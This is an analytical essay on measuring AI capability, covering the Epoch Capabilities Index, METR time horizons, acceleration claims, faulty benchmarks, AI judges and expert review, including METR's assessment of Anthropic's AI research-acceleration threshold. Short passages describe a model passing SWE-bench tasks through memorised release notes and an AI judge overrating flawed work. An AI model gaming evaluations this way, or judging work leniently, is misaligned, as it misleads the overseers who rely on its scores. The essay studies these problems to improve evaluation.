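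The close fit shows that ECI rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of hours. It doesn't show whether equal gains in capability correspond to equal steps in ECI or in hours, but there are reasons to doubt that they correspond to hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and Claude Opus 4.5, released ten weeks earlier, at just under five. If every hour counted equally, those ten weeks would have brought more progress than the whole previous history of AI, and the same would be true of every later doubling.

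A problem slightly beyond someone's ability can take them ten times as long as one slightly within it, so a tenfold difference in working time may reflect a modest difference in difficulty. That would be another reason to measure ability by the logarithm of working time rather than by the hours themselves. An employer who pays by the hour could still reasonably prefer to use hours, despite METR's uncertainty about how long its tasks take people.

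### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. In another analysis, Epoch AI divides the record by date and finds that growth sped up by 90% in April 2024. It also finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. These estimates predate the index's move to a Bayesian fit, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates to November 4, 2026.

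The first reasoning models came five months after the April date, so they can't be the whole explanation if that date is right, but it may be wrong. Ho and colleagues found a break in the same month, with growth rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a 1.95-fold increase, just short of the doubling they had required to count an acceleration as detected. When they ran their detector on artificial data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the detector as a prompt for further investigation, not as proof.

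The comparison of 14 points with 6 also depends heavily on how the scale is spaced. The record-setting models without reasoning ran from about 126 to 138 on the index, and the reasoning models from about 137 to 162, so the two rates cover almost entirely different parts of the scale. If a point in the upper part represented less than half as much improvement as a point in the lower part, the reasoning models' advantage would disappear.

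In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for the acceleration in four metrics: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each metric, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It compared the curves by fitting them to early data and measuring how well each predicted the following six months.

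The first three metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines fit the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others, though several other curves fit almost as well. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that developers have not focused on in training. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in pace hard to detect.

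The three metrics overlap, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. ECI includes some of the same mathematics benchmarks, and all three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. All three also use the same S-shaped curve.

Critics suggest that new tests could have produced the bend. Around 2024, researchers introduced many benchmarks that require long chains of reasoning. If these separate reasoning models more sharply than older tests separated earlier models, steady improvement could look like acceleration. Epoch AI's equation gives each benchmark its own slope, but this corrects for the problem only if all benchmarks follow the same basic curve. The four-metric check makes a fluke in a single index less likely, though it can't rule out an effect from the new tests. Acceleration in programming and mathematics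 remains a reasonable reading of the evidence.

A change of scale could remove the acceleration. Someone could label each level of capability with the date on which a model first reached it. These labels would correctly rank the models that set records, and progress would always be one year per year. On a linear scale of hours, progress was accelerating even when the time horizon was doubling at a constant rate.

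### Claude Mythos Preview and the pace of separate companies

Anthropic looks for changes of pace in AECI, its internal version of the index, by fitting two straight lines with a break between them and comparing their slopes. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the company's evaluations, AECI combines internal and public benchmarks, and its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend, which prompted claims that AI development had sped up. Claude Opus 4.7 was only about 1.0 point above it.

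Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives less dramatic explanations for Mythos's result. A single result may be a fluke, and it hardly changes the best estimate of the trend. Anthropic had been behind on ECI and may simply have caught up. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times larger, and a company can't keep increasing its computing power at that rate. Opus 4.7's result fits a one-off jump better than a lasting change of slope, but Opus 4.7 is a smaller model, so its result is weak evidence of what will happen when Anthropic builds another large one.

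The blogger nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that the acceleration happened at different laboratories at different times. A trend drawn through the best model from any company can hide such differences. The claim can be checked against the scores that Epoch AI published with its estimate of 14 points a year. The table shows how much each company's best score rose in each half-year.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
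|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| Anthropic | 8.7 | 7.0 | 12.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 10.7 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| Best of the three | 4.8 | 7.6 | 7.4 |

The best score rose by almost the same amount in each of the last two periods, while Anthropic's gains nearly doubled from one to the next and Google DeepMind's fell almost to zero. This supports nostalgebraist's description. The scores are uncertain by two or three points in either direction, and some from late 2024 are uncertain by more, so only the larger differences mean much.

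If the scores are taken at face value, Anthropic gained more than OpenAI in the first half of 2026, however the scale is stretched. Anthropic went from 150.0 to 162.5 and OpenAI from 155.1 to 161.7. Anthropic started lower and finished higher, so its gain includes all of OpenAI's. The claim that Anthropic sped up is less secure because it compares gains on different parts of the scale, from 143 to 150 and from 150 to 162.5, and stretching the scale could change which is larger.

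The same test sorts other common claims:

| Claim | Survives any change of scale that keeps the order? |
|---|---|
| o1 scored higher than GPT-4.5, which came out ten weeks later | Yes |
| GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and no later model for much more than three months | Yes |
| The best open-weight models are four months behind | Yes |
| The best open-weight models are 8 points behind, about as far as GPT-5 is behind GPT-5.5 | No |
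| Reasoning models improve more than twice as fast as others | No |
| Progress sped up by 90% in April 2024 | No |

The claim about GPT-4's lead comes from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It relies only on model rankings and dates, but it is not a pure measure of progress either, since companies that release small upgrades more often will take the lead from one another more often. Epoch AI reports the lag of open-weight models in both months and points. The figure in months is safer because it depends only on when a closed model first reached the same level.

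Even a ranking can change when Epoch AI recalculates the index. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in data up to December 2025, but a quarter of a point behind in data up to August 2026. Their uncertainty intervals overlapped both times.

### Forecasting without equal steps

Supporters of a common scale can accept most of this criticism and still use the scale for forecasts. A forecaster needs a regular pattern that continues, whether or not equal steps on the scale mean equal gains. The forecaster can extend the pattern and convert the result into something observable, such as the expected score on a known test or the date a model will pass it. Stretching the scale doesn't change that prediction if the forecaster adjusts the curve to match.

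The choice of curve matters because a straight line on one scale is an exponential on another. Forecasters can test that choice against later results. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line through the leading ECI scores up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year of progress. Comparing curves by their predictions, as Epoch AI does, is therefore a good way for forecasters to choose one, though six months of accuracy is weak evidence about the next three years.

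Rules for developers also differ in whether they require equal steps. A ban on models above a certain score requires only a reliable ranking near that score. A rule that limits gains to ten points a year also requires equal steps, because otherwise it could be strict at one level of capability and lax at another.

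## Does a general score predict performance in a particular field or in real work?

A few more points on a general index matter to a hospital or a software company only if they bring better results in its own work. Supporters of a common scale expect higher scores to bring such results, because scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. Critics point to models that lead on nearly every test and still can't finish ordinary jobs. Both can be right because they are talking about different predictions. A general score might predict a model's result on another benchmark, its performance on tasks that need judgment, or its usefulness in a job, and the evidence is much better for benchmarks than for jobs.

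### From one benchmark to another

In Zhu's test, a plain average of eleven benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in scores on a held-out benchmark. But those models differed widely in strength, and buyers usually compare models of similar strength. If a buyer's shortlisted models had average scores spread only a third as widely, and the prediction errors stayed the same size, the average would account for about 27% of the variation.

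Models also differ on questions that look too easy to separate them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on each of four tries, which takes 16 correct answers out of 16. On that measure the same five models averaged 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

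GPT-6.2 Astra is right 97.8% of the time on a single try and gives 16 correct answers in a row 92.4% of the time. If its mistakes were random, the second figure would be 70%. It is higher because the model fails mostly on the same few questions every time. Users could work around these failures if they knew where to expect them.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, most often miscounted objects and misjudged positions. People, by contrast, did best on the image questions and worst on those about arithmetic, rules and language, so a person's sense of what is easy is a poor guide to where a model will fail.

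The benchmark doesn't show that people are more consistent than models. Individuals got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the leading models' single-try scores, and nobody had to answer a question 16 times. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so the results show where simple mistakes occur but not how often an ordinary user will encounter one.

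Even here, a model's rank in one category is a good guide to its rank in another. Across the 18 models, the rank correlation between the mathematical and algorithmic questions, which are mostly text, and the vision questions is about 0.9. The exceptions can be large, as two models' scores on the stricter measure show:

| | Mathematical and algorithmic | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 93.3% | 47.9% |
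| GPT-6.1 Terra | 86.6% | 71.4% |

Someone who chose between these two on the text questions would pick the wrong one for reading photographs.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its hacking score

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and also trained a version that kept it. This came close to a single-model experiment that could show whether abilities rise and fall together. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

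| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, so a developer can deliberately change a model's ability in one field. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model differs from the old one mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Some of that training probably taught skills that hacking also requires, such as finding errors in code. Moonshot may also have missed some of the material it wanted to remove.

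The released model's general abilities look strong. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Constantin reports only hacking figures for the uncut version, so we can't tell from them whether the cuts also weakened the model's coding. Running both versions on a wide range of tests would show whether they did.

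### From checkable tasks to judgment

Most general scores come from tasks whose answers a program or an answer key can check, and developers can also train models most easily on these kinds of task. A general score may therefore overstate a model's ability at work where success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, such as choosing a research direction.

METR had seen signs of this before its latest update. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. Later, METR found that results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks, which code can pass without being good enough to use.

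For the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The result for philosophical arguments is easier to interpret because it includes a human comparison. Researchers discard many of their own ideas too, so the failure of the evaluation designs would be more informative if we also knew what share of human designs the same reviewers would accept. A score of zero also doesn't show how far a model is from success, so two models that both score zero may differ a good deal.

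Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that AI can be worse at something and still be improving at it. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and expects general training to carry over to them. Such a lag can still mean a very large gap today. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a two-year lag makes the horizon on these tasks about 100 times shorter than on tasks that are easy to check.

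If the lag were constant, a forecaster could correct for it by adding two years to each date. But Todd allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other abilities, and in those areas the lag would grow. One round of results can't show which is happening. METR would have to give several generations of models the same judgment tasks, which would need to be easy enough for some of the models to succeed.

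### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Companies that build AI can also measure how well it does their own work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", which the company defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI published a second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, that gives more detail on where its agents' performance remains uneven. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports one of the main figures, that agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours.

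Naam compares OpenAI's data and similar data from Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon with time horizons extrapolated from general scores. All figures are for an 80% chance of success. The times below, except the 26.7 hours, are calculated from his ratios, assuming he used the same internal figures throughout.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon on internal tasks | about 12 minutes | about 9 minutes |
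| Horizon extrapolated for the company's own model | about 6.6 hours (33 times as long) | about 6.2 hours (41 times) |
| Horizon extrapolated for the leading models on September 1 | 26.7 hours (133 times) | 26.7 hours (177 times) |

The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare results for the same company's model. The larger ratios partly reflect any lead another company had at the time.

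Naam gets the extrapolated horizons by converting ECI scores into hours, not by measuring performance on METR's tasks, so an error in the conversion could create a gap that doesn't exist. A rough check suggests that this isn't the main problem. On METR's usual curve, an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 33 hours, which is close to the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra.

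The choice of an 80% success rate matters more. If agents finish 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, OpenAI's internal 50% horizon is probably around two hours. Dividing 33 hours by two gives a ratio of about 16.5, half of Naam's 33. This estimate is rough because its figures come from two sources that may not cover exactly the same tasks, but the gap is large at either success rate.

The best reply to Naam is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to make an unworkable idea work, whereas METR checks that its tasks have a solution. If 15% of the internal tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. With METR's usual slope, this cuts the 80% horizon to about a fifth of its length, but the 50% horizon only to two-thirds.

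Familiarity with the code could also widen the gap. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code and need less time for the same work. Errors in METR's human times could also contribute, though ErnestScribbler found that even a large error in one direction would change the horizons by a factor of only 2.3. Several such differences multiplied together could produce a ratio of 33 without any mistake in METR's measurements.

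Naam's comparison is a strong argument against reading METR's chart as a record of how much real research a model can do, which METR also warns against. It is a weaker argument that the chart mismeasures what it covers.

Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. Slower growth would undermine forecasts more than a constant gap would. Impossible tasks don't explain it, because a steady share of them would shorten every horizon by about the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. A change in the tasks people delegate might explain it. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks, so a two-hour task from October may be harder for an agent than a two-hour task from June. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to settle the question.

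Nobody outside Anthropic can yet make the same comparison for its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

### Freelance projects that a client would accept

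The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that people have paid for. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that its 240 projects come from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Together they took professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000, or roughly 25 hours and $580 each. An agent attempts a whole project, and human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

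When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. At about the same time, the best model on GDPval matched or beat professionals in nearly half of comparisons. Both tests cover paid work and compare the AI's output with a professional's, yet the success rates differed by a factor of almost 20.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, the highest rate up to then. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The center thinks none of the three Fable 5 products it shows as examples would pass as finished work.

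The center also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as the humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from the humans. For one project, a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A client would discover this by opening the 3D file, but agents are still bad at that kind of work, so an AI judge can miss the problem.

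Human working time doesn't predict success on these projects either. Success rates stay flat or rise slightly as projects get longer, so the center couldn't calculate a meaningful time horizon. Agents take minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the Remote Labor Index and similar tests to correlate with real usefulness. But they say the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean AI can do a whole job. A freelance designer also has to find clients, work out what they want, and deal with changes halfway through, and none of that affects an agent's score.

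### When a general score is good enough

A model with a clear lead on a general index is likely to do better on most text-based work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They found that AI improves gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. The study included only tasks that a language model could attempt in text, so the finding doesn't extend to tasks involving photographs or 3D models.

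A general score is enough for drawing up a shortlist. A law firm with 30 candidate models can drop the ones that are a generation behind without testing them, unless a model was built specially for legal work. To choose between the last three, the firm needs more than general scores, because those differ only slightly and the models may differ more on the firm's own tasks.

A general score can predict a model's success rate in a field only after someone has tested several models of different strength on that field's tasks and worked out how the success rate varies with the general score. A forecaster could then estimate how the next model will do in that field, but should expect a larger error if the developer has changed what goes into training, as Moonshot did. For a safety threshold, an unexpectedly high general score is a good reason to start testing for dangerous abilities. A modest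 score doesn't justify skipping those tests, because a developer can strengthen one ability without moving the average much.

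## Does a common scale remove the need for experts in each field?

A biosecurity official who tests a model in biology normally needs a biologist to interpret the results. Supporters of a common scale hope it would let most readers understand results without an expert. If evaluators reported every field in the same unit, anyone could compare, for example, a model's four-hour time horizon in molecular biology with its one-hour time horizon in contract law, just as a legislator can compare the prices of a hospital and a bridge without knowing how to build either.

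The legislator can do this because surveyors and engineers estimated both prices. A time horizon requires similar work. Before an evaluator can report the four-hour figure for molecular biology, someone must choose the tasks, time people on them, grade the model's answers, remove faulty tasks and check that the model had the right tools. Someone must then decide whether a four-hour horizon warrants safeguards and what it means for a laboratory.

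### Choosing tasks and timing people

Molecular biology includes a lot of laboratory work, where a language model can only advise, and a lot of computer work, which an agent can do in full. Both take hours, so measuring tasks in hours doesn't help in choosing which kind to test, and that choice can easily decide the result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, which reports on the eight-week trial with 153 novices, compares written tests to a driver's manual, which people can memorise without being able to drive.

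Work at a computer also varies a good deal. *BixBench3* (2026), a test with tasks the size of a whole research study, notes that earlier biology benchmarks mostly consist of questions or isolated analyses. Models took 11 to 18 minutes per problem on average in one of those earlier benchmarks. An evaluator with only tasks like these probably couldn't measure a time horizon of several hours.

A common unit makes gaps in a set of tasks visible. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, reports that METR's original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, although most of the progress of 2025 fell in that range. A reader can see that 14 is a small number without knowing programming. But filling a similar gap in biology takes a biologist, who can tell which tasks are typical of the field and which are merely long.

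Evaluators who time people on laboratory tasks have to decide whether to count waiting, which is rarely an issue in software. Suppose a task takes three hours of work at the bench and 16 hours of waiting while bacteria grow overnight. It is a three-hour task if evaluators count only the bench work and a 19-hour task if they count everything, so the choice could change a model's horizon by a factor of about six. A biologist may also spend part of the wait checking the cultures, so someone who has done the work has to decide which hours count.

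The time a problem takes also depends on whom the evaluator times. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. One problem took about a day for a co-author of the paper it builds on, but Chandra and colleagues think other experts with the right background would have needed several days. They also doubt that anyone could attempt more than a fraction of the set, so an evaluator probably couldn't time one physicist on all 50 problems.

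Once the times have been collected, a statistician can fit the curve and calculate the uncertainty without knowing any biology. Bean and colleagues found that most benchmark articles lack uncertainty estimates, and a common scale could do much to fix this, because fitting it can produce error bars for every model. But statistics can't supply evidence of construct validity, because evidence that a test measures laboratory skill has to come from people who have that skill. Of the articles in the review, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions are contested.

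### Grading answers and finding faulty tasks

A program can check whether a DNA sequence codes for the right protein, but not so easily whether an explanation of why some cells died is correct. Physics answers can also be hard for a program to check, because they are often formulas with many equivalent forms. To avoid having another language model judge whether two formulas matched, Chandra and colleagues gave the agents a value for each quantity and compared the final numbers, so anyone can repeat the grading. Even so, after the final runs they found that two questions had left a convention unspecified, and they had to widen the answer key. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, warns that a matching number doesn't prove that the argument behind it is valid.

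OpenAI has twice had to bring in engineers to check the same software benchmark, even though software should be the easiest field to grade automatically, because a program can run the code. In 2024 the engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, each three times, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, covering the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

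| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | The tests require a function with a particular name, which the task description never mentions |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | The description covers one bug, but the tests check the repair of three |
| Other | 5.1% | Various |

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that failed all of them couldn't score above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Nobody could have found the faults from the scores alone, because a faulty test lowers scores just as a hard problem does. An index fitted to the scores would have counted the faults as difficulty.

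Some models passed tasks that should have been almost impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the task description omitted. The model had learned of it from the software's release notes. An engineer who reads that reasoning can recognise that the model relied on memory, but the solution still adds to the score as if it showed skill.

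OpenAI audited tasks that o3 tended to fail, so its engineers could find tests that reject correct code but had little chance of noticing tests that accept wrong code. The 59.4% figure also applies only to the audited tasks, not to the other 362.

Experts' answers can be wrong too. Chandra and colleagues at first marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems, but the experts then rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. Astra was right each time, and its final score was 49 out of 50. If, say, three of these errors had stayed in the answer key, it would have scored 46.

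Three marks can matter a lot near the top of a common scale's S-shaped curve. If a test with a slope of 2 were the only evidence, a score of 92% instead of 98% would put a model about 17 ECI points lower, which is most of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The index's other benchmarks would reduce the error's effect, but finding the error still required physicists.

### Checking that the model had what it needed

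A failed task can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the evaluator didn't bring it out. In the physics test, Claude Opus 5.5 solved one problem without web access but gave no valid answer with it, because it repeatedly hit its output length limit. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 failed a different problem because they applied formulas for five dimensions to a question about four. All of these failures score zero. An engineer could find the output limit in the logs, but a physicist is needed to recognize that the formulas were wrong.

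Testing different tools and instructions is expensive when tasks are long. Edison Scientific ran 13 models on 20 BixBench3 tasks. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43, so one attempt by every model at every task costs about $11,000. Few evaluators could repeat that for each plausible change to the tools or instructions. A biologist who reads a failed run and sees that the model lacked the right database can tell them which change is worth testing.

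### Anthropic's threshold of twice the old pace

Measuring a model's time horizon in molecular biology doesn't show whether its developer should add safeguards when the horizon reaches four hours or forty. That depends on how long a trained person takes to do the steps of making a dangerous virus, and on which steps beginners usually fail at.

A threshold for general progress should be easier to assess, and Anthropic has one. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must observe or expect that capabilities are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic's own index, AECI, measures the pace.

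METR was well placed to check how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. They estimated that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

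That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. "Twice as fast" is only meaningful if equal differences in score represent equal gains in capability, and the scores don't establish that.

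The figure also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Choosing between these explanations requires knowledge of how the companies train and test their models, which the index doesn't provide.

People who had seen the internal evidence disagreed about it. Brinsa reports that METR's team was not unanimous about the doubling. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the recent acceleration, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. METR writes that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from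 figures in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The two sides also differ on whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The company said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes from METR's report that it already has. Cotra roughly calculates that doubling overall progress would require researchers to work about ten times as fast. An informal poll of Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure of 12, though METR treats the poll as very loose evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

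Specialists had disagreed over similar evidence before. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and wording of a staff survey. In July, Kwa (2026) inferred from an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher gets done, and noted that others at METR disagreed. Both disputes were among experts in a single field, AI research. Putting the results on a common scale gave them a number to debate but did not resolve their disagreement about what it meant.

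### What a finished number tells a laboratory

Once the evaluator has dealt with all this and published the four-hour horizon, readers can compare it with horizons in other fields, but a laboratory still has to work out whether the model would be useful in its own field. In physics, for example, Astra solved 98% of problems that would typically take a world expert up to about a day, yet Chandra and colleagues report that autonomous agents had not achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

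They explain that a well-defined calculation comes late in research, after someone has found a good question and turned it into something calculable. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard, and they dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. The researchers admit they can't quantify these impressions. Still, a reader who saw only the 98% would have no reason to suspect these weaknesses.

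Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading every time horizon together with diagnostic plots, especially when the set of tasks is new. The plots can show that human time is a poor guide to difficulty in a field, but a biologist would want to know more. Edison Scientific found that agents could carry out many analyses in a row but had trouble reliably following a set plan from raw data. A time horizon in hours wouldn't have shown this problem, which a laboratory can act on by having someone check the intermediate results.

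### Spending expertise once

Supporters can accept most of this and still defend the scale, because far more people read a test's results than build the test, and it would be wasteful if every reader had to hire an expert. About 30 specialists contributed problems to the physics test, but anyone can now download the problems and run a model on them. Running Astra with web access cost $116.

This saving in expert work lasts only as long as the test does. Chandra and colleagues expect solutions to some of their problems to be published, and one appeared soon after their experiments. PHYRD's researchers plan to keep adding problems from new papers, and for each update they have to check the theory, derivations and scoring again. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since had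 to audit that benchmark too. Benchmark builders therefore continue to need experts, although each round of expert work still serves many readers.

Software can take over part of the checking. For the audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI used an automated pipeline that examines models' attempts and flags tasks likely to be faulty. Bean and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to cut 2,189 articles to 522 before their 29 experts began reading. When tested on 50 articles that people had already sorted, the model scored 84% on a measure that penalises both wrongly kept and wrongly dropped articles.

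Mistakes at that rate are tolerable in a review of 445 benchmarks, where one missing article hardly matters, but they would be harder to accept in a test of whether a model can help someone make a virus. One AI judge accepted almost three times as many freelance projects as human evaluators did, which is a reason for caution wherever a wrong answer can look right.

An index may be all the outside help a person needs to choose a general assistant. Someone who writes letters and summarises reports can pick one of the leading models and switch if it disappoints. They don't need an expert because they already know what a good letter looks like, and a bad one wastes only a few minutes. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a patient who asks a model about a drug dose, because the patient may not recognise a wrong answer until it has done harm.

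### When models surpass the experts

All this checking relies on people who can tell right answers from wrong ones, and in some fields models now do better than those people. Virologists averaged about half of o3's score on the Virology Capabilities Test. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading agents can match world experts at calculation even in specialised areas, and that these agents have more breadth than any individual.

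Experts can still check a stronger model for a while. The physicists had overlooked errors in their own solutions, but they could confirm them once Astra's answers differed from theirs. Checking a disputed step is usually easier than solving the whole problem, so experts could review only the answers where the model and the key disagree.

With this approach, nobody checks the solution when the expert and the model make the same mistake. Shared mistakes are more likely if the expert used a model to prepare the solution, as some contributors to the physics test did. Benchmark builders could reduce the risk by having a second expert solve a random sample of the problems without AI, including ones on which the first expert and the model agree.

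Time horizons are also hard to extend to tasks that no person can complete. These tasks have no human completion time, so evaluators can only guess where they belong on the scale. The measure then depends more on experts' estimates, just as experts are becoming less able to judge the work.

Some fields have a check that doesn't rely on anyone's opinion. Mathematicians can have a computer verify a formal proof, and molecular biologists can run an experiment and see whether the cells survive. But experiments are slow, and somebody has to design one that tests the right thing. For other decisions, such as which line of research to fund, the outcome may not be clear for years. An expert who disagrees with a model about such a decision can't easily show which of them is right, and converting the result to a common unit doesn't help.

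### Which expertise moves, disappears and stays

A common scale removes the need to know two fields to compare results from them, and it removes much of the routine marking. Most other expertise is still needed, but by the people who build the test instead of those who read its results. Experts on the builder's team will probably settle disputed answers instead of reviewing every one. A common scale also creates work for measurement specialists, who have to judge whether a doubling on the scale supports the interpretation used in a policy.

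Deciding what to do with a score in a particular setting still takes expertise. A hospital needs doctors to decide which mistakes it can tolerate, and a biosecurity official needs virologists to say which step a beginner can't get past. A common scale removes the need for experts in each field for the many readers who only want to follow or compare progress, but not for the few who set thresholds or use a model where mistakes are serious. METR's own readers also depended partly on experts. Most of the key evidence was redacted, so they had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".
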